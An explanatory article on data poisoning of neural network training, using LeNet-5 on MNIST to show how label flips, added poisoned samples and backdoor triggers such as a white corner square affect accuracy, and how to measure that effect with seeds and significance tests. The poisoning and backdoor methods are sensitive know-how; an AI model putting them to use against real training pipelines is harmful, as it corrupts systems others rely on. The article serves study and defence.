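# Data poisoning of neural network training and its effect on accuracy, with LeNet on MNIST as the example

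## How a network is trained, and how that training can be corrupted

Data poisoning means deliberately corrupting training data so that the trained model makes errors an attacker wants. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure sets the weights using examples paired with correct answers, so anyone who controls some of the examples has some control over the weights.

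That control is often easy to get. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, point out that ordinary computer security keeps outsiders away from a system, while the builders of large training sets collect data from anonymous sources on the web. They cite a survey from the same year in which companies feared data poisoning more than any other attack on machine learning. To measure how much damage a given amount of poison does, researchers often start with something small. A common choice is LeNet, a network from the 1990s that reads handwritten digits, trained on a public set of digits called MNIST. Training LeNet takes little enough computation that researchers can repeat it many times with different amounts of poison.

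### MNIST and LeNet-5

MNIST holds 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Each is a 28-by-28-pixel greyscale picture of one handwritten digit, labelled with one of ten classes, 0 to 9. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) describes how the dataset was built from two collections held by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Census Bureau employees wrote one and high-school students wrote the other. NIST had intended the employees' digits, which were much cleaner, for training and the students' digits for testing. LeCun and colleagues mixed the two so that results would not depend on which collection a network had learned from. They also made sure that no student's digits appeared in both the training and test sets.

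The same paper introduced LeNet-5, the convolutional network most people mean by "LeNet". A convolutional layer slides a small window, here 5 by 5 pixels, across the image and computes a weighted sum at each position, producing a grid called a feature map. Every position in a map uses the same 25 weights and one added constant, so the map detects the same kind of stroke anywhere in the image. A subsampling layer then averages each 2 by 2 block of the map, which halves its height and width and discards the stroke's exact position.

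| Layer | Operation | Output | Trainable weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Digit with a blank border | 32 × 32 pixels | none |
| C1 | 5 × 5 convolution | 6 maps of 28 × 28 | 156 |
| S2 | 2 × 2 subsampling | 6 maps of 14 × 14 | 12 |
| C3 | 5 × 5 convolution over three, four or all six S2 maps | 16 maps of 10 × 10 | 1,516 |
| S4 | 2 × 2 subsampling | 16 maps of 5 × 5 | 32 |
| C5 | 5 × 5 convolution over all 16 maps | 120 numbers | 48,120 |
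| F6 | Weighted sums of all 120 numbers | 84 numbers | 10,164 |
| Output | Distance to one stored pattern per digit | 10 numbers | none at first |

The sizes follow from the width of the window. A window 5 pixels wide fits into a row of 32 pixels at 32 − 5 + 1 = 28 positions, and into a row of 14 pixels at 10 positions. The network has 60,000 weights, and four-fifths of them are in C5.

The output layer is unusual by today's standards. LeCun and colleagues drew a stylised 7 by 12 bitmap by hand for each digit, which is why F6 has 84 numbers. The network's answer is the digit whose bitmap is closest to F6's output. Later versions dropped this design. The standard teaching version, described in *6.6 LeNet* in the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, keeps the 1998 layer widths but simplifies the subsampling and ends in ten plain scores, one per digit. Two papers that both report results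 "on LeNet" may therefore have trained somewhat different networks.

### The loss and the update rule

Training needs a number that measures how wrong the network is. Write $x_i$ for the $i$-th training image, $y_i$ for its label, $\theta$ for all the weights together and $f(x_i;\theta)$ for the network's output. A loss $\ell$ measures the mismatch between output and label for one image, and the training loss is its average over all $N$ images:

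$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell\big(f(x_i;\theta),\,y_i\big)$$

The gradient $\nabla L$ lists how fast the loss would rise if each weight grew slightly. Back-propagation, an algorithm that works from the output layer back to the input, computes it. Moving every weight a little way against its gradient lowers the loss:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta-\eta\,\nabla L(\theta)$$

Here $\eta$, the learning rate, is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. Averaging over 60,000 images before every step is slow, so LeCun and colleagues updated the weights after each single image:

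$$\theta \leftarrow \theta-\eta\,\nabla \ell\big(f(x_i;\theta),\,y_i\big)$$

The weights then fluctuate around the path they would follow with the full average, but on a large set with many similar images they usually converge much sooner. Most current training compromises by averaging over a small batch. LeCun and colleagues made twenty passes through the training set, updating the weights once per image in each pass, for a total of 1.2 million updates. The update rule includes no check that $y_i$ is correct, so a poisoned image also produces twenty updates.

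Suppose an attacker has relabelled one image of a 7 as a 1. This example uses the teaching version of LeNet, which makes the arithmetic easiest. The usual softmax function converts the network's ten scores into probabilities, and the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability on the labelled digit. Suppose that partway through training, the network assigns this image a probability of 0.90 for "7", 0.05 for "1" and 0.05 for the other eight digits together. The loss is then 0.11 with the correct label and 3.00 with the false one.

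The last layer holds a set of weights $w_k$ for each digit $k$, and for this loss the update takes a simple form:

$$w_k \leftarrow w_k-\eta\,(p_k-t_k)\,h$$

where $p_k$ is the probability the network gives to digit $k$, $t_k$ is 1 for the labelled digit and 0 for the rest, and $h$ is the list of 84 numbers that F6 produces for the image. Under the correct label, the weights for "7" move by $+0.10\,\eta h$ and the weights for "1" by $-0.05\,\eta h$. Under the false label they move by $-0.90\,\eta h$ and $+0.95\,\eta h$. Both steps now point the wrong way, and they are nine and nineteen times as long as the correct ones. The harm also spreads beyond this one image. Other 7s produce similar numbers in F6, so their score for "7" falls too, and back-propagation carries the same false correction into the convolutional layers.

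One bad label still does little, because the loss is an average and thousands of correctly labelled 7s drive updates in the other direction. If a share $q$ of a group of 7s that the network cannot distinguish carry the label 1, the group's average loss is $-(1-q)\ln p_7-q\ln p_1$, which is lowest at $p_7=1-q$ and $p_1=q$. With a tenth of the labels wrong, the network becomes less confident but still classifies the images as 7s, and its answer changes only once $q$ passes one half. This calculation depends on the 7s being indistinguishable, but a network with enough weights can fit individual images, and an attacker can pick or craft images that have too few similar, correctly labelled images to outweigh them.

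### Where an attacker can act

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy that NIST published in March 2025, is the current reference for attack terminology. It divides attacks first by timing. Poisoning happens during training. In data poisoning, the attacker inserts or modifies training samples; in model poisoning, the attacker controls the model's weights directly. Evasion happens after training, when the attacker alters an input, for instance by shading a few pixels of a 7 so that the trained network classifies it as a 1. Evasion doesn't change the weights, so the error disappears when the pixels are restored, whereas poisoning does change them and can cause errors on unaltered images.

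*Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (Ramirez, Kim and colleagues, 2021) uses the terms differently, reserving "evasion" for input changes that require no knowledge of the training data and calling the rest adversarial attacks.

A training run offers an attacker at least seven places to interfere:

- **Images.** The attacker overwrites pixels, for example with noise, and leaves the label as it was.
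- **Labels.** The attacker leaves the picture alone and changes the answer, as with the 7 above.
- **Added samples.** The attacker appends poisoned images and leaves the originals in place. This is a different intervention from overwriting them, and a 2018 experiment on LeNet compared the two.
- **Sample order.** The images and labels stay clean, but the attacker chooses the sequence in which they drive updates.
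- **Starting weights.** The attacker picks the numbers from which training sets out.
- **Training code.** The attacker edits the loss, the update rule or a library that the code calls.
- **Hardware.** The attacker causes faults in the memory or processor that carries out the updates.

Vassilev and colleagues sort access into six capabilities, which fit most of this list. Control of training data covers the images and the added samples. A "label limit" means that someone other than the attacker assigns the labels, which results in clean-label poison, whose labels look correct to a human. Model control covers the weights. Source code control covers the training program, and they specifically mention its random number generator, which usually sets both the starting weights and the shuffling of the samples. A small edit to the generator can therefore affect two of the seven places. The other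 two capabilities are controlling test inputs and querying the model. None of the six covers hardware, and they leave attacks on the underlying platform to conventional cybersecurity.

How many of these places an attacker can reach depends on who does the training. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three situations. In the first, the victim trains a network from scratch on collected data. In the second, the victim takes a finished network and trains it further on a smaller set (fine-tuning). In both, the attacker typically reaches only the data. In the third, the victim pays an outside firm to do the training, and a dishonest firm can reach everything. But the customer will normally test the delivered network before using it, and one that reads digits badly would fail, so a dishonest firm has a stronger reason to keep accuracy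 high than the attackers in the other two situations.

### Three aims

LeNet-5 is a convenient target for example attacks because it was the core of a commercial system that read millions of bank cheques.

An indiscriminate attack lowers accuracy on inputs in general. For example, if an attacker scrambles the labels of many thousands of training digits, the cheque reader then misreads digits of every kind. Vassilev and colleagues classify this as an availability attack, because a cheque reader that is wrong too often is useless.

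A targeted attack causes errors on chosen inputs, or on one chosen class, while the rest stay correct. The attacker might want the 1 on one particular cheque read as a 7. A backdoor is a learned rule that gives the attacker's answer whenever an input carries a trigger. Here the attacker adds a small white square to the corner of some training images and labels them all 9, and afterwards any digit with a white square in that corner comes out as a 9. Vassilev and colleagues class both as violations of integrity. They add that backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that need control of training data and of test inputs, since someone has to put the square on the cheque. (Their third category, privacy, concerns leaks of data and has no direct bearing on accuracy.)

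This difference affects whether an attack can be detected by monitoring a network's clean accuracy, the share of unmodified test images it classifies correctly. An effective indiscriminate attack lowers clean accuracy, and Vassilev and colleagues say that routine monitoring usually catches such attacks. A targeted attack on a single image lowers it by at most one test image in 10,000, or 0.01 percentage points, and has no effect on it if the image is not in the test set. A backdoor can be just as hard to detect this way, because no ordinary test image carries the square.

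### What the attacker knows

An attacker's knowledge is separate from their access, so someone who knows every weight in a network may still be unable to add a sample to its training set. In the NIST taxonomy, a white-box attacker knows the training data, the architecture and the training settings. Researchers make this strong assumption mainly to test the worst case. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing and can at most send queries. Gray-box attackers fall in between. They may know the architecture without the weights, or the weights without the training data.

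Ramirez and colleagues define the gray-box category much more broadly. Their attacker may know the architecture, the weights and the training data, and lacks only knowledge of the defence. A "gray-box" result in one paper can therefore depend on nearly as much attacker knowledge as a "white-box" result in another.

An attacker who knows little about a network can still poison its training data. Flipping labels at random requires no knowledge of the network. For more elaborate poison, Cinà and colleagues describe a workaround in which the attacker collects similar data, trains a substitute network, designs the poison against the substitute and then uses it on the real target. This takes little effort with MNIST, since anyone can download the digits and train a LeNet.

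### From spam filters to neural networks

Vassilev and colleagues date the first known poisoning attack to 2006, when Perdisci and colleagues fed misleading traffic to a system that generated signatures for detecting computer worms. Many accounts start instead with the 2008 attack by Nelson and colleagues on SpamBayes, a spam filter that learned which words were typical of spam. Goldblum and colleagues describe the poison as messages labelled as spam but full of words from legitimate mail, which made the filter give legitimate mail a higher spam score after training. The attacker could take these words from a sample of the victim's mail or, without one, from a dictionary. An attacker doesn't need to change any labels to poison a spam filter. Ramirez and colleagues describe a variant in which the attacker sends innocent-looking messages from a blacklisted address, so that the filter itself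 marks them as spam and later trains on them.

In 2012 Biggio and colleagues studied poisoning attacks on support vector machines, classifiers that separate two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. A few samples near the boundary determine its position, so one well-placed poisoned sample can have a large effect. Biggio and colleagues searched for the position at which the sample would do the most harm after retraining. Ramirez and colleagues report that a single poisoned sample was enough to raise the error on MNIST digits to between 15% and 20%.

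That search is much harder against a neural network, because its training problem can't be solved exactly. With a support vector machine, an exact solution lets the attacker calculate how the final boundary shifts when a poisoned sample moves. In 2017 Muñoz-González and colleagues approximated this calculation for neural networks by simulating several training steps and then computing backwards through them to see how a change in the poison would alter the final error. This used so much memory that they crafted their poison one sample at a time. Goldblum and colleagues note that Muñoz-González's team applied the method only to a single-layer network, which is much simpler than LeNet.

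## Setting up the measurement: a clean baseline and the size of chance variation

The accuracy drop is clean accuracy after normal training minus clean accuracy after poisoned training, in percentage points. An error in either figure changes the drop by the same amount. On MNIST a good network misclassifies about one digit in a hundred, so a badly trained baseline or an unlucky run can easily change the result more than a small amount of poison does.

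A sound measurement takes five steps:

1. Train the network on the clean training set until the loss stops falling.
2. Poison a copy of the training set and leave the test set alone.
3. Start again from fresh random weights and train on the poisoned copy with the same settings.
4. Test both networks on the same unmodified test images.
5. Repeat everything with several random seeds. A seed is the number that fixes the starting weights and the shuffling of the samples.

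"The same settings" in step 3 is ambiguous when the attacker adds samples, because each pass through the data then contains more updates. When LeCun and colleagues added 540,000 harmless distorted copies to the 60,000 training digits, they kept the total at 1.2 million updates, so the network trained on each image only about twice. Doing the same with poison reduces the number of updates from each clean digit, while keeping the number of passes fixed trains the poisoned network for longer. Either choice is defensible if the write-up states it.

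### What LeNet-5 scores without poison

LeCun and colleagues reported two test error rates for LeNet-5. The error settled at 0.95% after about ten passes through the 60,000 original training digits. When they added distorted copies of those digits to the training set, it fell to 0.8%, or 82 misread images. The 0.95% figure is the right baseline for a poisoning experiment that uses no distorted copies.

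Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, retrained a variant of LeNet-5 using code descended from the software of the 1990s. They left out the hand-drawn output bitmaps, trained for thirty passes without distortions and got an error of 0.82%. *On Accelerating Deep Neural Network Mutation Analysis by Neuron and Mutant Clustering* (2025) lists a LeNet-5 with 98.71% accuracy (1.29% error), and *Deep Microcompression* (2026) starts from one with 99.42% (0.58% error). But these two networks differ in size. The first has 186,020 weights, three times as many as the original LeNet-5, while the second takes up 145 kilobytes, or about 36,000 weights at the usual four bytes each.

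A clean LeNet should have between 0.6% and 1.3% error, and a baseline of 3% or more suggests a fault in the training. But error varies too much between versions of LeNet to use a baseline from another paper. A poisoned network with 1.3% error could be half a percentage point worse than the same network trained on clean data, or no worse at all.

### The poison fraction

Let $N$ be the number of original training samples and $k$ the number of poisoned ones. With replacement the training set keeps its size, and the poison fraction is $k/N$. With addition the set grows to $N+k$, and authors divide by either number. For MNIST, with $N=60{,}000$:

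| Poisoned images $k$ | $k/N$ | $k/(N+k)$, addition only | Clean images left after replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 10% | 9.1% | 54,000 |
| 18,000 | 30% | 23.1% | 42,000 |
| 30,000 | 50% | 33.3% | 30,000 |
| 60,000 | 100% | 50% | 0 |

Whether the poisoning rate is measured as a share of the original training set or of the enlarged one makes little difference at 1% but a large difference at 50%. If $k$ poisoned images are added to $N$ clean ones and $p$ is their share of the enlarged set, then $k/N=p/(1-p)$. An attacker who wants 30% of the enlarged set to be poison must add 25,714 images to MNIST's 60,000, rather than the 18,000 that would equal 30% of the original set.

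Adding poisoned images leaves all 60,000 clean images in the training set, whereas replacing clean images with poisoned ones removes some. A drop in accuracy after replacement therefore combines the harm from the poison with the harm from having less clean data. LeCun and colleagues had already found that LeNet-5 does worse when trained on 15,000 or 30,000 digits than on all 60,000. Training a third network on only the $N-k$ remaining clean images separates the two effects. This control makes any comparison of replacement with addition, such as the 2018 experiment on LeNet, easier to interpret.

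The size of a targeted attack should be given as a share of the targeted class as well as of the whole training set. Six hundred relabelled 7s are 1% of the MNIST training set but roughly a tenth of its 7s, and the second figure is a better guide to how the attack will affect accuracy on 7s.

### Chance in the test images

A test set is a sample, and a different 10,000 digits would give a slightly different error. If a network's true error rate is $e$ and the test set has $n$ images, the standard error of the measured rate is

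$$\sqrt{\frac{e(1-e)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.01\times 0.99}{10{,}000}}\approx 0.001,$$

or 0.10 percentage points at 1% error. A 95% interval extends about twice that far in each direction, from 0.8% to 1.2%. Yadav and Bottou also reconstructed 50,000 MNIST test digits that nobody had ever distributed. Testing on all 60,000 would cut the standard error to 0.04 points. Their LeNet-5 did somewhat worse on the recovered digits, at 1.08%, but across many kinds of model the ranking on the official test set almost perfectly matched the ranking on the new one. This is reassuring for poisoning experiments, which depend on differences between models more than on absolute error.

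Suppose the clean network misreads 100 test images and the poisoned one 120. Treated as two independent measurements, the difference of 0.20 points has a standard error of about 0.15, and nobody could call it real. The measurements aren't independent, though, because both networks read the same digits. Say that 80 of the errors are shared. The poisoned network then gets 40 images wrong that the clean one gets right, and the clean network gets 20 wrong that the poisoned one gets right. McNemar's test uses only these 60 disagreements. If the two networks were equally good, each disagreement would be as likely to go one way as the other, and the difference between the counts would have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{40+20}\approx 7.7$. The test statistic is

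$$\chi^2=\frac{(40-20)^2}{40+20}\approx 6.7,$$

which equally good networks would reach or exceed about one time in a hundred.

Yadav and Bottou recommend essentially the same calculation and extend it to many comparisons on one test set. An experimenter who tries $K$ poison fractions has $K$ chances of a fluke, and the simplest correction divides the permitted error probability by $K$. By their formula, a result of 40 against 20 remains significant with about ten comparisons, and their own example of 40 against 10 remains significant with more than 4,500.

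### Chance in the training run

McNemar's test can show that a particular poisoned LeNet is less accurate than a particular clean one, but not whether the poison or the starting weights caused the difference. Telling these causes apart requires training LeNet several times on both the clean and the poisoned data, with different starting weights each time.

In *Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep Learning Software Systems*, Pham, Qian and colleagues trained LeNet-5 on MNIST sixteen times with identical data and settings. The best run reached 99.0% accuracy. Four runs ended between 8.6% and 19.7%, around the level of guessing, which the researchers attribute to unlucky starting weights. With this set-up, a comparison of one clean run and one poisoned run could show a drop of 90 points even if the poison had no effect. When they fixed every seed, the failures disappeared, but accuracy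 still differed by up to 1.2 points between runs because graphics processors add numbers in a varying order, which changes the rounding. Part of that spread comes from the small test set of 2,500 images.

Sixteen runs with four failures are an extreme case. For networks that train properly, Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, gives a way to estimate the spread. He trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, 60,000 times for each of several training lengths. After long training, an error on one test image told him almost nothing about errors on the others. If $\varepsilon_i$ is the share of runs that misread image $i$, the variance of the test error between runs is then

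$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i).$$

Images that every run gets right, or every run gets wrong, don't add to the variation between runs. Suppose that every LeNet misreads 50 particular digits and half of all runs misread each of another 100. The average error is 1%, and the standard deviation between runs is $\sqrt{100\times 0.25}=5$ images, or 0.05 points. By the same formula, the standard deviation can't exceed 0.10 points at this error rate. Measured values on MNIST are similar in size. *Learning Compact Boolean Networks* (2026) gives standard deviations of 0.02 to 0.13 points for small networks built from logic gates.

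Jordan's formula may well fail for poisoned networks. He found much larger real differences in quality between runs when the training and test data came from different distributions, and poisoning deliberately creates such a mismatch. An experimenter should therefore measure the spread among poisoned runs directly rather than assume it equals the spread among clean ones. Giving a clean and a poisoned run the same seed doesn't help much. Jordan confirmed an earlier finding that changing a single bit in the starting weights can produce the full variation between runs, though this depended on the length of training.

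The number of seeds needed depends on the size of the drop. If runs have a standard deviation of 0.10 points, the difference in means between five clean and five poisoned runs has a standard error of $0.10\times\sqrt{2/5}\approx 0.06$. A drop of 0.20 points would stand out, while a drop of 0.05 would need about thirty runs of each kind to reach two standard errors. Coakley and Gundersen (2026), in *Measuring Deep Learning Performance*, say that most studies use three to ten runs. They ran each model a hundred times and found that accuracies in image classification mostly roughly follow a bell curve, so a mean and standard deviation usually describe them well. Listing every run takes one more line and would reveal failures like those of LeNet-5.

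Each seed should change more than just the starting weights. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) attributes only a small part of the variation in benchmark results to starting weights, and much more to how the data is split into training and test sets. It recommends randomising as many sources of variation as possible. The choice of images to poison is one such source in a poisoning experiment, so the experimenter should draw a new set for each seed.

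### What to record besides overall accuracy

Overall accuracy can hide the effect of an attack. SecML-Torch's *Poisoning Attacks*, a tutorial for a software library that tests the security of neural networks, swaps the labels of half the 0s and half the 1s in a training set of 10,000 digits. The trained network scores 81.6% overall but classifies only 3 of the 85 test 0s correctly.

Error per class makes that visible. Each digit has only about 1,000 images in the full test set, so at a 1% error rate the standard error is 0.3 percentage points, three times the overall figure. A confusion matrix counts how often the network gave each of the ten answers for every true digit. In the tutorial, the network classified 76 of the 85 zeros as 1, but only 10 of the 126 ones as 0, even though the attack was symmetrical. With exactly half the labels wrong, neither answer has a majority, so small random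 differences in training can determine which one the network predicts, and another seed might reverse the result.

The network's confidence, the probability it assigns to the correct digit, can fall while accuracy stays the same, as in the example where a tenth of the 7s had the label 1. Average confidence or average loss on the test set can therefore reveal poison too weak to cause errors.

For targeted attacks and backdoors, the main figure is the attack success rate. It should exclude test images that already belong to the attacker's chosen class. SecML-Torch trains a backdoor whose target is the digit 1, adds the trigger to all 1,000 of its test images and reports a success rate of 43%. But 126 of those images are 1s. If the network still classifies all of them as 1, the success rate on the other digits is 304 out of 874, or 35%. The baseline is how often a clean network classifies the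 same triggered images as the target class.

These measures need repeated seeds of their own, because a small spread in accuracy doesn't guarantee a small spread in other measures. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) examines how often a network's answer provably stays the same under small changes to the input, and reports a standard deviation of 28.8% across ten seeds.

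### How measurements go wrong

In the label-swapping example, the baseline network scored 72.4% and the poisoned network 81.6%, so poisoning appears to have raised accuracy by about nine points. Part of the reason is that the code trains the "normal" network on data from the tutorial's earlier backdoor example, in which a fifth of the images carry a trigger and a false label (the accompanying text gives the share as 10%). An earlier run of the same network in the tutorial, with the same data and settings, scored 63.3%. These two runs should have been equivalent, but they differ by about as much as the baseline and poisoned networks do. The tutorial's accuracy figures therefore can't support any claim about poisoning, although this doesn't make the software wrong, since the tutorial is meant to demonstrate the library's functions.

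One cause of a poor baseline is undertraining. The tutorial makes a single pass through the data, whereas LeNet-5 needed ten to twelve passes to converge. An undertrained baseline has clean accuracy far below 99% and a loss that is still falling when training stops. Undertraining also increases chance variation. In Jordan's experiments, the standard deviation between runs was 0.56 points after four passes, 0.19 after sixteen and 0.15 after sixty-four. The tutorial also turns off shuffling, which matters because the training digits are partly grouped by writer. Yadav and Bottou found that about half the images in a typical batch of consecutive MNIST training digits come from a single writer.

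A smaller training set also raises the baseline error and exaggerates the damage from designed poison. A smaller test set can be unrepresentative, because students wrote the digits in the first half of the MNIST test set and employees wrote the cleaner digits in the second half, which contribute little to the total error. Testing on the first 1,000 images, as SecML-Torch does, is therefore harder than testing on the full set, while testing on the last 1,000 could miss real damage.

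Poison in the test set is harder to notice because the results look plausible. If an experimenter pools all 70,000 digits, relabels a tenth of them and only then splits off the test set, about a tenth of the test labels are wrong and even a perfect network scores about 90%. Measured accuracy then drops by about one percentage point for each percent of labels poisoned. The experimenter can detect the fault by scoring the clean network on the same test set, where it will lose just as much accuracy. Test images can also leak into the training set with false labels. The network may memorise them, and its errors then cluster on those images.

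The graph usually shows when an experiment used only one seed per setting, because the error goes up, down and up again as the poison fraction rises, by more than the standard error would explain. Using the best of several clean runs as the baseline gives a smoother graph but overstates every drop in accuracy. Jordan split his test set in two and found that the top quarter of runs on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other, so the best run's lead was almost entirely luck.

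## Random corruption of images and labels

A network starts to classify 7s as 1s once more than half of the 7s in its training data are labelled as 1s. An attacker who picks each false label at random must mislabel far more images, because the false labels are split among nine wrong digits. Adding noise to the images without changing their labels usually does even less harm.

Random corruption requires no knowledge of the training data, which is partly why it is weak. *A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks* (Deng, Garg and colleagues, 2020) proved for one statistical method that an attacker who hasn't seen the training samples is strictly weaker than one who has.

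### The label-noise threshold

Suppose an attacker gives a share $q$ of the training images a wrong label, chosen uniformly from the other $K-1$ classes. Among many images that look alike, the true label then has a share of $1-q$ and each wrong label a share of $q/(K-1)$. The true label remains the most frequent as long as

$$1-q>\frac{q}{K-1}\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad q<\frac{K-1}{K}.$$

With ten digits and errors spread evenly among the wrong labels, the correct label remains the most common as long as fewer than 90% of the labels are wrong. If 80% are wrong, 20% of the 7s are still labeled "7", and only 8.9% are labeled as each other digit. A network that fits these shares would still classify them as "7", with a confidence of 20%.

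Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, extended the argument to ambiguous images. If an image belongs to class $k$ with probability $p_k$, it receives the label $k$ after flipping with probability

$$\tilde p_k=\frac{q}{K-1}+\left(1-\frac{qK}{K-1}\right)p_k.$$

Below the limit, the bracket is positive, so flipping labels does not change which class is most probable. Given unlimited data, a network that correctly learns the class probabilities after flipping therefore makes the same decisions as one trained on clean labels.

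The limit falls to one half if every class has one fixed wrong label, for example if some 3s are labelled 4 and some 4s are labelled 5. All the wrong labels in a class are then the same, so the true label is the most common only while $1-q>q$. The limit can be lower for ambiguous images. Suppose an image is a 3 with probability 0.55 and a 4 with probability 0.45, and 40% of all labels are shifted to the next digit. The image is then labelled 3 with probability 0.6 × 0.55 = 0.33 and 4 with probability 0.6 × 0.45 + 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.49. The more likely label is now 4, although the image is more likely to be a 3, but few MNIST digits are this ambiguous.

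Priebe and colleagues tested both limits on MNIST with a LeNet-like network of two convolutional layers followed by two fully connected ones. Accuracy declined very slowly until the share of wrong labels neared 0.9 for uniform flips and 0.5 for shifts to the next digit. But they trained for only three passes through the data, and the result depends heavily on the number of passes.

### Finite data and memorisation

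In a finite training set, a wrong label can by chance outnumber the correct one among similar images. If 80% of labels are flipped uniformly at random to other digits, 20 similar images of the same digit will have on average four correct labels and fewer than two of each wrong one. But more often than not, at least one of the nine wrong labels will appear four or more times. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016) likewise states that large networks should in theory need no correction for uniform flips, but may benefit from it in practice because their training sets are finite.

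A network can also memorise wrong labels one by one. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues replaced every label in CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, with a random one and trained several standard networks without changing their settings. A convolutional network with 1.6 million weights reached 100% accuracy on the random training labels and 9.78% on the test set, where guessing gives 10%. Trained on the true labels, the same network scored 85.75% on the test set. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories, a larger network fitted 95.20% of the random labels. When only some of the CIFAR-10 labels were random, the networks still fitted all the training labels, and test error rose steadily with the share randomised.

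*A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017) reports, however, that networks learn simple patterns shared by many examples before they memorise individual ones. Baygorrea and Gomes (2026) measured this on MNIST in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, using uniform label flips and ten seeds per setting. Their network had 669,706 weights, eleven times as many as LeNet-5, and no convolutional layers.

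| Labels flipped | Best clean accuracy | Pass with the best accuracy | Clean accuracy after 200 passes | Wrong labels memorised after 200 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.6% | 109 | 98.5% | none to memorise |
| 20% | 97.3% | 6 | 85.5% | 98% |
| 40% | 96.5% | 5 | 65.9% | 98% |
| 60% | 94.8% | 4 | 43.0% | 97% |
| 80% | 86.3% | 3 | 20.0% | 96% |

With 40% of labels flipped, accuracy drops by 2 percentage points if training stops at the best pass and by 33 if it runs to the end. After five passes, the network still gave the correct digit for 95.7% of the training images whose labels were wrong. It began memorising the wrong labels after about ten passes, so the three passes used by Priebe and colleagues were too few to show this. A victim would not need clean labels to stop near the best pass, since stopping based on accuracy on 1,000 held-out images with equally noisy labels came within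 0.8 points of the best accuracy on average.

The final accuracies are close to the share of correct labels, roughly as if each test digit took the label of the most similar training digit. When Baygorrea and Gomes replaced every label with a wrong one, accuracy fell to 0.5%, far below the 10% expected from guessing. The network learned to avoid the true label because it was the only one that images of a digit never carried. When they instead drew every label at random from all ten digits, accuracy was 10.1%.

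Shifting labels to the next digit caused errors before any memorisation. With 40% of labels shifted, the network gave the false label for about a fifth of the mislabelled digits after a single pass through the training data. It gave the next digit for correctly labelled images almost as often, so it had learned the attacker's rule for part of each class instead of memorising individual images.

Memorising wrong labels doesn't always lower accuracy. In *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs on 5,600 correctly labelled photographs, plus 1,400 pictures of cars randomly labelled "cat" or "dog". Smaller and shallower networks got worse at telling cats from dogs as they memorised the car labels. Larger, deeper convolutional networks reached their best accuracy after they had fitted every random label. The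 same pattern appeared when the randomly labelled pictures showed cats and dogs, so it doesn't depend on the mislabelled images being unrelated to the task. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová proved that this can happen in a simplified mathematical model, but they leave open why large networks show it.

This leaves some doubt about LeNet-5, which has about one weight per MNIST training image. Their networks ranged from roughly one to a hundred weights per image, so LeNet-5 resembles the smallest of them. It may also have too few weights to memorise every training label. Zhang and colleagues constructed a two-layer network that can fit any labelling of $n$ images with $d$ pixels using $2n+d$ weights. For MNIST that is 120,784 weights, about twice as many as LeNet-5 has, though fewer might also be enough.

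Published figures for the same noise level also vary widely. *NCSAM Noise-Compensated Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Noisy Label Learning* (2026) reports CIFAR-10 results with 60% uniform label flips. A baseline trained with stochastic gradient descent, the usual update rule, scores 48.50%. A second baseline, labelled only as cross-entropy training (the usual loss), scores 76.26%, and the paper's own noise-tolerant method scores 89.00%. A reported drop in accuracy from 60% flips is therefore hard to interpret without the training details.

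Label flips can even help if new ones are made throughout training. *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization* (2025) reports that flipping 10% of the labels used in the updates reduced memorisation and raised test accuracy on synthetic data. Wrong labels in a poisoned training set do not have this benefit, because they stay the same in every pass and the network can eventually learn them.

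Random label flips are also less harmful than ordinary human mistakes. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) compared the two at equal rates on CIFAR images and found that networks memorised the human errors more readily. People tend to mislabel confusing pictures, whereas most of the pictures affected by random flips are clear.

### A hundred random labels for every clean one

Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, kept all the clean MNIST digits and added randomly labelled ones. At the highest setting they added 100 for every clean digit, so randomly labelled digits made up 99% of the training set. A four-layer convolutional network still reached 91% accuracy on clean test digits, while a perceptron, which has only one layer of weights, reached 40%.

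A random label is correct one time in ten, so with 100 random labels for every clean one, about 11 of every 101 labels are right and 90 are wrong. The share of wrong labels is 89.1%, just under the 90% limit, so the result is consistent with the threshold. Rolnick and colleagues also tested uneven noise, with 20 noisy labels per clean one. Accuracy stayed close to the result for uniform noise until the most common false label was nearly as frequent as the correct one, which also fits the threshold.

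They attribute the robustness to averaging within each batch. A batch of 128 images contains on average only 1.3 from the clean set. The updates from the rest largely cancel because their labels are spread evenly across the digits, leaving a small net update towards the correct labels. Larger batches cancel more of the noise and gave higher accuracy in their tests.

But Baygorrea and Gomes's network ended at 20% accuracy even though a smaller share of its labels were wrong, 80% compared with 89% for Rolnick and colleagues. One difference is that Baygorrea and Gomes overwrote labels, which left 12,000 correct ones, whereas Rolnick and colleagues kept all 60,000. The number of clean labels had a large effect in Rolnick and colleagues' 2017 experiments. To reach 90% accuracy, the network needed about 2,000 clean digits when there were ten noisy labels for each, and about 10,000 when there were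 fifty.

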